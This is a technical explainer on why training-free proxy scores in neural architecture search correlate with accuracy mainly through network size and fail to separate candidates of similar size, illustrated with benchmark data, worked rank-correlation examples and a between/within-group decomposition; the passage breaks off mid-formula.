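# Proxy metrics that reward a single visible property: why they fail between similar candidates and across tasks, and how this relates to Goodhart's law

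## Choosing a neural network design by a cheap score

A proxy metric is an easily measured number that people use in place of the goal, a quality that takes more work to measure. Some proxies agree well with the goal across a wide range of candidates because they track one visible property, such as size. These proxies are of little use for choosing between candidates of the same size, and they may become useless when the task changes. The best measurements of this pattern come from neural architecture search, the automated choice of a neural network's design. There, the proxy is usually a score that researchers compute on an untrained network, and the goal is the network's accuracy after full training.

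Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Training-free NAS Metrics*, tested one such score, from a search method called NASWOT. The score measures how much the pattern of active units in an untrained network changes from image to image within a batch. They drew 100 networks of mixed sizes at random from a published collection, kept the one with the highest score, and looked up its accuracy after training. Over five repetitions, the selected networks averaged 69.3% on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. Dong and Yang (2020), who published the collection in *NAS-Bench-201*, report that its best network reaches 73.5%. Yang and colleagues then drew from groups of networks with the same parameter count (number of adjustable weights). The NASWOT score did worst of all the scores they compared within these groups, and picking a network at random was better on average.

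Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A weak correlation between score and accuracy among networks of equal size need not be an example of Goodhart's law, because the correlation can be weak in a random sample before anyone has searched for high scores.

### Search spaces, cells and operations

A search space is the set of all designs from which a search may choose. White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of the field, put the common ones at anywhere from a few thousand designs to more than 10^20. They define the task as follows: given a search space, a dataset, a training procedure and a budget of time or computation, find the design with the highest validation accuracy, which is accuracy on examples held back from training. In symbols, the search looks for the design *a* that minimises

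L_val(w\*(a), a), where w\*(a) is the set of weights w that minimises L_train(w, a).

L_train and L_val are the network's errors on the training and validation examples. The inner problem, finding w\*(a), is the ordinary training of a single network, and in principle the search has to solve it again for every design it considers.

Most search spaces in the experiments discussed here consist of cells. A cell is a small pattern of operations, and a network stacks many copies of one cell inside a fixed skeleton, so choosing a network means choosing a cell. In NAS-Bench-201, the collection from the opening example, a cell has four nodes and six connections between them, and each connection uses one of five operations. Two are convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights (3×3 or 1×1) over the image or an earlier layer's output and compute a weighted sum at each position. The third is average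 pooling, which replaces each patch with its mean and has no weights. The fourth is the skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged, and the fifth removes the connection. This gives 5^6 = 15,625 cells, of which only 6,466 are structurally distinct.

Only the convolutions in such a network have weights, so its parameter count depends on how many convolutions of each kind its cell contains, not on where they sit. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the group at 1.05 million parameters has 135 members. This is the number of cells with four 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolution, because there are 15 ways to place the four and 9 ways to fill the other two connections with weightless operations. Position does affect accuracy. The space contains a version of ResNet, a well-known human-designed network, and Dong and Yang found it about one percentage point less accurate on CIFAR-100 than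 the best network with the same parameter count.

One percentage point of accuracy is a large difference in this setting. Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained about 423,000 networks on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, for *NAS-Bench-101*. More than half exceeded 90% accuracy and the best reached 94.3%, so most of the candidates lie within about four points of each other. Replacing one 3×3 convolution in a cell with a 1×1 convolution lowered validation accuracy by 1.16 points on average, and replacing it with a pooling operation lowered it by 1.99. Structurally similar candidates, which match in size or differ by one or a few design choices, can therefore differ in accuracy by as much as researchers hope to gain from a search.

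### Why searches use substitutes for training

Training one NAS-Bench-201 network takes about 0.7 GPU hours on CIFAR-10, 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and 4 on a reduced version of the ImageNet photographs, according to *Optimal Transport Kernels for Sequential and Parallel Neural Architecture Search* (2020). (A GPU hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor.) Training all 15,625 networks once on CIFAR-10 would therefore take one processor about fifteen months. NAS-Bench-201 is a small search space with small images. DARTS, the most widely used research space, holds about 10^18 designs, too many to train with any amount of hardware. Li, Hoang and colleagues report in *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) that even a search that trains only the candidates it visits takes from a few hundred to some thousands of GPU hours.

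The one-shot estimator avoids most of this computation by training a single large network, the supernet, which contains every candidate as a part. At each training step, researchers pick one or more candidates at random, run a batch of data through the corresponding parts, and update the weights there. Many other candidates share those weights, so no candidate has weights fitted to it alone. After training, researchers estimate a candidate's accuracy by running validation images through its part of the supernet. Ning, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures*, found that the supernet's estimates are biased towards simple candidates early in training, and that longer training reduces this bias by an amount that varies with the search space.

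Training-free proxies, also called zero-cost or zero-shot proxies, score networks without training them during the search. Most pass one small batch of data through a network with random weights and reduce the activations or gradients (the rates at which the error would change with each weight) to a single number. Parameter count, the simplest proxy, needs no data. In *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022) computed 13 such scores on 28 combinations of search space and task. Computing one score for one network took 2.6 seconds on average.

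Li and colleagues compared the two routes on a single search space, with ImageNet accuracy as the goal. The one-shot search used 200 GPU hours and found a network with 74.4% accuracy. The best of the training-free searches used 37 GPU hours and reached 73.6%, while a search by parameter count took about two minutes of GPU time and reached 72.9%. These small gaps help explain why people use the fast scores. But it is hard to tell from the final accuracy of one search whether a score has identified anything about a design beyond its size. To find out, one has to compare whole rankings.

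### Measuring agreement between two rankings

A search uses a proxy only to rank candidates, so the proxy's scale does not matter. Researchers therefore compare the order of the scores with the order of the accuracies, usually using two versions of rank correlation and top-K precision. Both correlations run from -1 for reversed orders through 0 for unrelated orders to 1 for identical orders. The six networks below are invented, with two networks in each of three sizes.

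| Network | Parameters (millions) | Score | Rank by score | Accuracy (%) | Rank by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 57 | 2 | 94 | 1 |
| B | 1.2 | 60 | 1 | 93 | 2 |
| C | 0.8 | 38 | 4 | 91 | 3 |
| D | 0.8 | 41 | 3 | 90 | 4 |
| E | 0.4 | 19 | 6 | 86 | 5 |
| F | 0.4 | 22 | 5 | 85 | 6 |

Spearman's correlation is the ordinary linear correlation, computed on ranks. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of candidates and d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. Each of the six networks has ranks that differ by one, so Σd² = 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83.

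Kendall's correlation (τ) is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Six networks make 15 pairs. The score orders 12 of them correctly and 3 incorrectly, so τ = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60. Kendall's correlation is often lower than Spearman's on the same data, as it is here, so a Kendall value should not be compared with a Spearman value.

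Top-K precision is the share of networks in a proxy's top fraction K that are also in the top fraction K by accuracy. For K = 1/2, the score selects B, A and D, but the three most accurate networks are A, B and C, so the precision is 2/3. For K = 1/3, it selects B and A, which are the two most accurate, so the precision is 1. For K = 1/6, it selects only B, but A is the most accurate, so the precision is 0. On short lists, the precision varies a lot with K.

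All three wrongly ordered pairs (A and B, C and D, E and F) contain networks of equal size. The within-group correlation, the correlation among candidates that share a visible property, is -1 for every size in this list, although the overall correlations of 0.83 and 0.60 would count as good results for a training-free proxy. Parameter counts alone would have ordered the other 12 pairs just as well.

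Real correlations are often about this large. *A Deeper Look at Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.73 between parameter count and CIFAR-100 accuracy across 1,000 randomly drawn NAS-Bench-201 networks. A proxy can correlate fairly well with accuracy overall and still be imprecise at picking the top networks. Ning and colleagues tested a one-shot estimator in the DARTS space and obtained a Kendall correlation of 0.51, but only 31% of the networks it placed in the top 5% belonged there, which is still six times the share expected from random choice.

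### The benchmark tables

Computing any of these measures requires the true accuracies, and large published tables of trained networks made this practical. Because the networks in these tables are already trained, anyone with a new score can compute it for thousands of them, look up the accuracies, and sort the networks into groups of equal size if the question calls for it.

| Table | Number of networks | What varies | Tasks | Where the accuracies come from |
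|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | about 423,000 | cell | CIFAR-10 | training |
| NAS-Bench-201 | 15,625 | cell | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, reduced ImageNet | training |
| NATS-Bench, topology version | the same 15,625 | cell | the same three | training |
| NATS-Bench, size version | 32,768 | width of each layer | the same three | training |
| NAS-Bench-301 | about 10^18 | cells | CIFAR-10 | prediction by a fitted model |
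| TransNAS-Bench-101, cell level | 4,096 | cell | seven vision tasks | training |
| TransNAS-Bench-101, macro level | 3,256 | depth, and where resolution and width change | the same seven | training |

For NAS-Bench-101, Ying and colleagues trained each network three times at each of four training lengths. This produced more than five million trained models and would have taken one of Google's specialised chips over 100 years. NATS-Bench, by Dong, Liu and colleagues (2020), reuses the cells of NAS-Bench-201 and adds a second space whose networks share one cell and differ only in the number of channels (parallel feature maps) in each of five layers. With eight possible widths per layer, there are 8^5 = 32,768 combinations. Larger models tend to be more accurate throughout this second space, so a proxy that does well there may measure little more than size. The tables are still in use, and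 *GreenFactory* (2025), which combines several training-free proxies into one prediction, describes NATS-Bench as a way to standardise comparisons.

In *TransNAS-Bench-101*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021) made it possible to test whether a score remains useful when the task changes. They trained each of 7,352 networks on seven tasks using the same indoor photographs, which took 193,760 GPU hours. Two of the tasks are classification, and the others include labelling every pixel of an image, reconstructing an image from a compressed form, and working out how an image's pieces were shuffled.

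NAS-Bench-301 provides predicted rather than measured accuracies, because nobody can train all 10^18 networks in the DARTS space. For *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020) trained about 60,000 of these networks and fitted models that predict accuracy from the design. On networks kept out of the fit, the better models reached a Kendall correlation of about 0.82 with the measured accuracies, ignoring differences below a tenth of a percentage point. A researcher who tests a proxy on NAS-Bench-301 is therefore comparing it with another, much better estimate of accuracy.

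A table of trained networks ranks every design in its space, so a test that covers every entry has no sampling error. The ranking is still noisy, because training starts from random weights and the same design scores slightly differently each time. Dong, Liu and colleagues took the top 20% of networks in the topology space and compared their ranking by average accuracy with their ranking from one randomly chosen run per network. The Kendall correlation between the two was 0.77 on CIFAR-10, 0.70 on CIFAR-100 and 0.77 on the reduced ImageNet. Some of the disagreement between any proxy and a table must therefore come from noise in the table, especially among the best networks. A table also records results under only one training recipe, and Dong and Yang acknowledge that using the same settings for every network may put some designs at a disadvantage.

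It is less clear whether results from these tables hold in larger spaces. Every entry can be fully trained only when the space is tiny by the standards of the field, and Zela and colleagues warn that findings may not carry over. Their example is local search, which improves a design by small changes. Earlier work found that it did well on the tables but not in realistic spaces, though Zela and colleagues also use their own benchmark to correct part of that account. Dong and Yang are more hopeful. They found that three search methods ranked in the same order on NAS-Bench-201 as on the much larger NAS-Bench-101, and they take this as preliminary evidence that observations generalise, but it covers only search methods. For training-free proxies, Ning and colleagues found that the order does change with the space. A NASWOT-type score was the best of those they tested in three cell-based spaces,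 while synflow did better in two spaces where the choices concern depth, width and similar settings.

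## What the common training-free scores compute and what each rewards

The best score changes from one search space to another partly because the scores measure different things. Several came from pruning, which deletes the least useful weights from a network. These scores originally ranked the weights within one network, and researchers later summed them over all the weights to rank whole networks. Other scores compare a network's responses to different images, and the simplest only count its parts.

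### Parameter and FLOP counts

A k×k convolution from C_in channels to C_out channels has k² · C_in · C_out weights. It uses every weight at each of the H × W output positions, so it performs k² · C_in · C_out · H · W multiplications. The FLOP count is the total number of floating-point operations in the whole network, including these multiplications.

Parameter count and FLOPs both measure a network's size, but they can differ in how well they predict accuracy. In NAS-Bench-201, the skeleton fixes every layer's channels and resolution, so a 3×3 convolution has nine times the weights of a 1×1 convolution in the same place and needs nine times the multiplications. Ning and colleagues therefore found the same Kendall correlation with accuracy, 0.606, for both counts. The counts diverge when width and depth vary, because a wide layer near the end of a network has many weights but applies them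 at few positions. In a space of ResNet-type networks with variable width and depth, the correlation was 0.334 for parameters and 0.600 for FLOPs.

Few scores did better than these counts. On NAS-Bench-201, only NASWOT (0.611) and jacob_cov (0.608) exceeded the counts' 0.606, and the margins were too small to matter.

### SNIP and gradient norm

SNIP estimates how much the network's error L would change if one deleted a weight θ. Deleting a weight means moving it from θ to 0, and the gradient ∂L/∂θ gives the rate of change along the way, so the estimate is

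SNIP(θ) = |θ · ∂L/∂θ|.

For a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2, the estimated change is 1. The network's score is the sum of these estimates over all weights. Gradient norm doesn't multiply by the weight and measures only the size of the gradients.

Both scores depend on how gradients change as they pass through the network. Training computes gradients from the last layer backwards, and each layer multiplies the gradient it receives. If most layers enlarge it, the gradients in the early layers become enormous. This is called gradient explosion, and it makes a network harder to train but raises both scores.

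Ning and colleagues compare two NAS-Bench-201 cells that differ by one connection. The cell with the highest SNIP and gradient norm scores is a plain chain of three 3×3 convolutions, and its network reaches 88.52% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding a skip connection from the cell's input to its output raises accuracy to 93.99% without changing the parameter count, but lowers the SNIP score from 3,063 to 36.66 and the gradient norm from 1,922 to 18.74.

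The difference comes from how SNIP changes across layers. Without the skip connection, it grows about 405-fold from the last convolution in the cells to the first, compared with only about fivefold when the connection is present. The skip connection adds a second signal to the convolutions' output, which increases its variance. The normalisation step that follows therefore divides by a larger standard deviation, which also shrinks the gradient during backpropagation.

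### SynFlow

SynFlow uses no images. It replaces every weight by its absolute value, removes the normalisation and the nonlinear functions, and feeds in an input of all ones. For a simple chain of layers with weight matrices W₁ to W_D, the output then adds up to

R = 1ᵀ |W_D| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| 1,

where 1 stands for a vector of ones. R is a sum over all paths from an input to an output, and each path contributes the product of the absolute weights along it. The score is the sum of θ · ∂R/∂θ over all weights, with θ now positive. For a single weight, this term is the total value of the paths that run through it. Every path uses exactly one weight from each layer, so each layer's terms add up to R, and the score of a chain with D layers of weights is D × R.

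A network with 2 inputs, h hidden units, 1 output and every weight equal to 0.5 has 2h paths, each worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so R = 0.5h. With two layers of weights, the score is 2R = h. The parameter count is 2h + h = 3h, so doubling h doubles both the score and the parameter count. The table also includes two networks with a second hidden layer.

| Hidden units | Parameters | Paths | Value of each path | R | SynFlow |
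|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 24 | 16 | 0.25 | 4 | 8 |
| 24 | 72 | 48 | 0.25 | 12 | 24 |
| 4, then 8 | 48 | 64 | 0.125 | 8 | 24 |
| 8, then 4 | 52 | 64 | 0.125 | 8 | 24 |

The last two networks have different designs but the same score, because multiplying the widths in either order gives the same number of paths. The score also differs from a simple parameter count. Reaching a score of 24 takes 72 weights with one hidden layer but only 48 with two. At a given number of weights, a deeper network can have a much higher SynFlow score.

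Ning and colleagues prove a general version of this for fully connected layers with ordinary random weights. Inserting a layer of width K multiplies the expected gradients of the existing weights by (a√K)/2, where a is a constant set by the weight initialisation, typically √6. With that value and K = 64, the factor is about 9.8. These factors multiply together as layers are added, and on NAS-Bench-201 the scores range from 0 to 7.55 × 10⁴⁹.

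In that space and in two others, the networks with the highest SynFlow scores were the largest ones. But SynFlow does not merely restate parameter count, because the two differ a lot as predictors of accuracy. On NAS-Bench-301, SynFlow's Kendall correlation with accuracy was 0.201 and parameter count's was 0.515. In a part of NAS-Bench-101, the correlations were -0.063 and 0.274.

### NASWOT and jacob_cov

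The activity patterns that NASWOT compares between images are those of the ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input (off) and pass a positive one through (on). If N_A is the number of units and d(i, j) the number that differ between images i and j, the score is

log |det K|, where K_ij = N_A − d(i, j).

The determinant is small when two images switch on nearly the same units and larger when the patterns differ. The idea is that a network can learn to separate images more easily if it already responds to them differently.

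The determinant also depends on the number of units. Suppose there are two images and 100 units, of which 20 differ. K then has 100 on its diagonal and 80 elsewhere, and its determinant is 100² − 80² = 3,600. A network with 200 units, of which 40 differ, separates the images equally well in proportion, but its determinant is 200² − 160² = 14,400. For a batch of B images in general,

log |det K| = B · log N_A + log |det(K / N_A)|.

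Only the second term depends on how the images differ. The first is a measure of size.

Ning and colleagues suspected this from the formula and tried counting the ReLU layers instead. The count had a Kendall correlation of 0.88 with NASWOT on both NAS-Bench-201 and NAS-Bench-301, and 0.60 on part of NAS-Bench-101. It predicted accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 about as well as NASWOT did (0.613 against 0.611).

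Jacob_cov compares gradients instead of on–off patterns. For each image, it computes how the network's output would change with each pixel, and then it correlates these gradients between images. If σ₁ to σ_B are the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix and k is a tiny constant, the score is

−Σ [log(σ_i + k) + 1/(σ_i + k)].

Each bracketed term has a minimum of 1, reached when σ_i + k = 1. The score therefore cannot exceed −B, which is −128 for batches of 128 images, and it approaches this maximum as the images' gradients become uncorrelated. On NAS-Bench-301, the middle 80% of networks scored between −132.67 and −132.26, so their scores differ very little.

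Both scores rank 1×1 convolutions above 3×3 ones, and jacob_cov also ranks shallow cells above deep ones in the DARTS space. Ning and colleagues describe this as a preference for small receptive fields, meaning that each unit is influenced by only a small area of the image. The NASWOT formula partly explains the preference. A 3×3 convolution has nine times as many weights as a 1×1 convolution but feeds the same number of ReLU units, so it doesn't increase the size term. Yet the 3×3 convolution usually gives higher accuracy, as the swaps in NAS-Bench-101 showed.

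Of the NAS-Bench-201 networks that jacob_cov placed in the top 5%, only 8.7% were actually in the top 5%, compared with 5% for random choice. The same figure was 15.8% for NASWOT, 28.2% for parameter count and 32.5% for SynFlow, although SynFlow had the lowest overall correlation of the four.

### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel describes how training on one example changes the network's output on another. For a network f with weights θ and examples x and x′, it is

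Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)ᵀ ∇f(x′),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. For very wide networks, theorists have shown that this matrix, computed before training, largely determines how training will proceed. Errors along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue shrink fast, and errors along one with a small eigenvalue shrink slowly. The condition number κ = λ_max / λ_min, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, measures this imbalance, and a low value is better.

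Two examples with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a kernel with both eigenvalues equal to 1, so its condition number κ is 1. If the second gradient is (0.8, 0.6), the off-diagonal entries become 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, and κ = 9. Multiplying all gradients by ten would leave κ unchanged, so larger gradients alone don't improve a network's condition number, although they can improve its SNIP or gradient norm score.

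In *Unifying and Boosting Gradient-Based Training-Free Neural Architecture Search*, Shu, Dai and colleagues (2022) connect the two kinds of score. The trace of the kernel (the sum of its diagonal) is the sum of the squared gradient lengths over the examples. They prove that, with high probability, gradient norm and a form of SNIP are each at most a constant times the square root of the average trace. This form of SNIP adds up positive and negative terms before taking the absolute value, so the terms can cancel. The upper bound doesn't guarantee that the scores rank networks in the same order, since a network with a large trace may still have a small gradient norm, but the scores correlated strongly in their experiments.

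Their second theorem shows that the error of a sufficiently wide network on new data is at most its training error plus a term proportional to κ/M, where M is any of these gradient scores. For a fixed κ, a larger M reduces that term, but Shu and colleagues show that beyond a certain value of M, training may converge less well, which could raise the training error. The bound is therefore consistent with the result of Ning and colleagues, whose skip connection cut the gradient norm a hundredfold and improved accuracy.

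There is less evidence on what the condition number rewards, because the two large analyses of bias, by Ning and colleagues and by Krishnakumar and colleagues, did not include it. The search method TE-NAS combines it with a count of linear regions, the pieces of input space within which a ReLU network computes a linear function. For NAS-Bench-201, *InTrain* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Spearman correlations with CIFAR-10 accuracy of 0.72 for TE-NAS and 0.80 for the FLOP count.

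### Correlations with visible properties

Ning and colleagues looked at the top-ranked cells, which shows what a score rewards only at the extreme. Krishnakumar and colleagues instead correlated 13 scores with several visible properties over about 44,000 networks. The table shows some of their results. "Convolutions over pooling" is the number of convolutions in a cell minus the number of pooling operations, and cell size is the number of connections left in the cell. The weight norm measures the overall magnitude of the weights, and Zen-score measures how strongly an untrained network responds to random inputs. The last row gives the same correlations for accuracy after training.

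| Score | Convolutions over pooling, NAS-Bench-201 | Convolutions over pooling, NAS-Bench-301 | Cell size, NAS-Bench-201 | Skip connections, NAS-Bench-201 | Skip connections, NAS-Bench-301 | Parameter count, NAS-Bench-101 | Parameter count, NAS-Bench-301 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.29 | -0.29 | -0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weight norm | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.41 | -0.41 | -0.33 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
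| Zen-score | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.09 | -0.33 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| NASWOT | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.06 | -0.21 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| SynFlow | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.57 | -0.14 | -0.20 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gradient norm | 0.35 | 0.27 | -0.04 | -0.26 | -0.26 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| SNIP | 0.37 | 0.27 | -0.04 | -0.28 | -0.28 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| jacob_cov | 0.05 | -0.11 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.08 | -0.18 | -0.10 |
| Accuracy | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.35 | -0.06 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

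A perfect score would have the same correlations as accuracy, so the accuracy row is the baseline for the other rows. SynFlow's correlation with cell size is 0.57, which is excessive because accuracy's is only 0.35. The correlation for jacob_cov is also 0.35, so it shows no excess for cell size.

Only some training-free scores closely track a single visible property. On NAS-Bench-301, weight norm, Zen-score and NASWOT correlate with parameter count at 0.95 or above. A linear relation with parameter count accounts for about 90% of the variation in NASWOT (0.95 squared), compared with 38% for SynFlow, 25% for SNIP and 1% for jacob_cov. The last three scores respond to a mixture of properties, such as depth, the path of the gradients and kernel size.

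Krishnakumar and colleagues also used 100 trained networks to fit a model that predicts accuracy from all 13 scores together. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-100, its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.907 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.73 for parameter count, so the combined scores contain information beyond network size.

A score's bias toward a property also depends on the search space. NASWOT's correlation with the surplus of convolutions over pooling is 0.78 on NAS-Bench-301 but only 0.06 on NAS-Bench-201, even though the formula is the same.

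These are linear (Pearson) correlations, which a few extreme networks can distort. The choice of measure makes a large difference for accuracy and parameter count on NAS-Bench-101. Their Pearson correlation is 0.09, but *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.38.

Correlations also don't show which property causes a high score, because the properties are correlated with each other. Networks with more convolutions tend to have more parameters (a correlation of 0.78 on NAS-Bench-301), so SynFlow's correlation of 0.41 with convolutions over pooling could come entirely from parameter count. A partial correlation, which removes the linear influence of a third quantity, can check this. With parameter count held constant, SynFlow's partial correlation with convolutions over pooling, calculated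 from the published figures, is about -0.15, so the positive relationship becomes slightly negative.

Skip connections raise the same difficulty. On NAS-Bench-201, their number has a correlation of -0.28 with SNIP and -0.29 with parameter count. Parameter count falls because a connection that holds a skip cannot also hold a convolution. SNIP's correlation is consistent with the aversion that Ning and colleagues describe, but it does not show whether SNIP falls because of the gradients or because convolutions are missing. In the single-edit comparison, the skip connection displaced no convolution and SNIP still fell by a factor of 84, so missing convolutions do not explain the drop in that cell. Establishing how often this happens across the space would take many such pairs.

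### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Newer scores mostly recombine the same ingredients. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines the ideas behind NASWOT and jacob_cov into one score, weighted response correlation. For each activation layer, the score measures how strongly the activations and the gradients each correlate across different images. It adds up the absolute values of these correlation matrices, with weights that double from one layer to the next, and takes the logarithm of the determinant of the sum. The score is high when different images produce independent responses, especially in the late layers.

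As with NASWOT, adding before taking the determinant makes the score partly a measure of size, because a network with more activation layers has a larger sum even if it separates the images no better. The doubling weights strengthen this effect when depth varies. One more layer roughly doubles the whole sum, which adds about 64 × log 2 ≈ 44 to the score for a batch of 64 images.

Jing and colleagues' score has a Spearman correlation with accuracy of 0.812 on NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, compared with 0.750 for parameter count. On NAS-Bench-101, the correlations are 0.534 and 0.440, but a plain sum of weight norms does better than both, at 0.561. The score also depends little on the images, since its correlation on NAS-Bench-201 is still 0.784 when the input is random noise.

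InTrain, the score of Zhou and colleagues, uses random inputs and random labels from the start. Its first part measures how many dimensions a layer's activations really occupy. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal directions, the effective dimension is (Σλ)² / Σλ². Four equal variances give 4, while one large variance and three of zero give 1. The logarithms of these values, added over the layers, make up γ. The second part, o, adds up a "gradient health" for every array of weights: the standard deviation of its gradients divided by the largest absolute gradient, with a cap at 1. For a network of L layers, the score is

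γ · (1 + o) / log(L + 1).

Both γ and o are sums that grow with depth. Zhou and colleagues divide by the logarithm of L because, they argue, dividing by L itself would remove a real advantage of deep networks. The logarithm corrects only mildly for depth. If a network goes from 10 layers to 20 of the same quality, γ and o both double, the divisor grows by only about a quarter, and the score roughly triples. On NAS-Bench-101, InTrain predicts accuracy better than parameter count does, with a Kendall correlation of 0.56 compared with 0.43. These figures don't show how much of InTrain's success comes from size, because they don't include the correlation between InTrain and parameter count.

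Peng and colleagues came closer to answering that question with their SWAP-Score. Like NASWOT, it records which units are on for each image. Each unit then has one on–off pattern across the batch, and the score is the number of different patterns. With seven units and five images, there can be up to seven patterns, whereas counting one pattern per image would give at most five.

The count cannot exceed the number of units, so larger networks can score higher, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the score tends to favour them. With enough images, every unit has its own pattern and the score equals the number of units. This may be why its Spearman correlation with accuracy on 1,000 networks from the DARTS space fell from 0.933 with 8 images to 0.649 with 128.

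To counter the bias, Peng and colleagues multiplied the score by a bell-shaped function of parameter count, which favours networks near a chosen size. They also multiplied parameter count by the same function, to test whether the correction alone explained the improvement. It did on NAS-Bench-101, where the correction raised parameter count's Spearman correlation from 0.38 to 0.76 and corrected SWAP-Score reached 0.75. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, the correction left parameter count at 0.72 but raised SWAP-Score from 0.79 to 0.88, so the activation patterns there add information that size lacks.

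## Why a score can correlate well overall and still not separate similar candidates

Suppose a score measures only a network's size. If larger networks tend to be more accurate, the score will still correlate well with accuracy across a search space that mixes sizes. This correlation comes from pooling networks of different sizes, so it appears even if nobody optimises the score and the task never changes.

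### Between-group and within-group correlation

Sort the candidates into groups by a visible property such as parameter count. A candidate's score s is then its group's average plus the candidate's own deviation from that average, and its goal value y splits up in the same way. In the covariance of s and y, the cross terms vanish because the deviations average to zero inside every group. This leaves

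cov(s, y) = cov(group averages) + cov(deviations).

The variances split likewise. Let e_s² be the share of the variance in the score that lies between groups, and e_y² the same share for the goal. The group averages of the score then have e_s times the overall standard deviation, and the deviations have √(1 − e_s²) times it. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so dividing the equation by the overall standard deviations of s and y gives

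r = e_s e_y r_B + √((1 − e_s²)(1 − e_y²)) r_W.

Here r is the overall correlation, r_B is the correlation between the group averages (weighted by group size), and r_W is the within-group correlation, computed from the deviations.

For example, a score that follows network size closely might have e_s² = 0.95, e_y² = 0.70, r_B = 0.95 and r_W = -0.10. The between-group part of its overall correlation with accuracy is √(0.95 × 0.70) × 0.95 ≈ 0.775, and the within-group part is √(0.05 × 0.30) × (-0.10) ≈ -0.012. The overall correlation is about 0.76, even though a higher score goes with slightly lower accuracy among networks of equal size.

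The within-group correlation, r_W, has a weight of only 0.12 in the overall correlation. If r_W were -1, the overall correlation would still be 0.65, and if r_W were 1, it would be 0.90. Yet equal-sized networks in this example differ a good deal in accuracy. Because 30% of the variance in accuracy is within groups, the within-group standard deviation is √0.30, or 55%, of the overall standard deviation.

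The six invented networks from the explanation of rank correlation are an extreme case. The three size groups have average ranks of 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5 in both rankings, so r_B = 1. The order within each group is reversed from one ranking to the other, so r_W = -1. Differences between groups account for 32/35 of the variance in ranks, and differences within groups account for the other 3/35. The formula therefore gives 32/35 − 3/35 = 29/35, or about 0.83, which matches the Spearman correlation in that explanation.

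The formula is exact for any finite set of candidates and doesn't require normal distributions or straight-line relationships. But r_W pools all the groups, so it can hide a positive correlation among small networks and a negative one among large networks. In *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024) derive the formula for a population under two assumptions: the group averages are independent of the deviations, and every group has the same variances and covariance. Under the second assumption, r_W is also the correlation inside each group.

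For Spearman's correlation, the formula is exact only if the within-group part uses ranks from the whole set. Researchers usually rank each group separately, and Tu and colleagues found in simulations that the formula holds approximately in that case.

Statisticians and social scientists knew about this problem long before anyone scored neural networks. In 1950, the sociologist Robinson published an equivalent equation, solved for r_B, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. He called a correlation between group averages an ecological correlation and objected to colleagues using it as a substitute for a correlation between individuals. In the 1930 US census, the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents had a correlation of 0.946 across nine regions, but the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals.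 For foreign birth and illiteracy, the correlation changed sign, from -0.619 across regions to 0.118 across individuals. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the idea back to at least a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike.

Most of the variation in Robinson's data was within regions, so the overall correlation was far below the regional one. A score that tracks size varies mostly between groups, so its overall correlation stays close to the between-group correlation.

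Robinson also showed that the correlation depends on how coarse the groups are. It was 0.946 across nine regions but 0.773 across 48 states. Group width matters for proxies too, because networks in the same size group still differ in size. If a group covers networks from 1.0 to 1.5 million parameters, those differences alone can make r_W positive.

### Counting pairs

Kendall's correlation permits a simpler version of the argument, because it depends only on how many pairs a score puts in the right order. Suppose there are eight large groups of equal size. Two randomly chosen candidates fall in the same group one time in eight, so 87.5% of all pairs are between groups and 12.5% are within them. If the score orders 85% of the between-group pairs correctly and does no better than a coin flip within groups, the share of correct pairs is

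0.875 × 0.85 + 0.125 × 0.50 ≈ 0.81.

Kendall's correlation is the share of correct pairs minus the share of incorrect pairs, which is about 0.61 here. Perfect ordering within groups would raise it only to 0.74. Within-group pairs matter even less when there are more groups. With 100 equal groups, they make up about 1% of all pairs.

This calculation holds for any distribution of scores and accuracies, provided there are no ties. The groups have to be large because a candidate cannot form a pair with itself. With ten candidates per group, within-group pairs make up 11.4% of the total instead of 12.5%.

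Ties matter when one compares a score with parameter count, which gives every network in an equal-size group the same value. A common version of Kendall's correlation, which *GreenMachine* (2024) uses to evaluate training-free proxies, is

τ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)),

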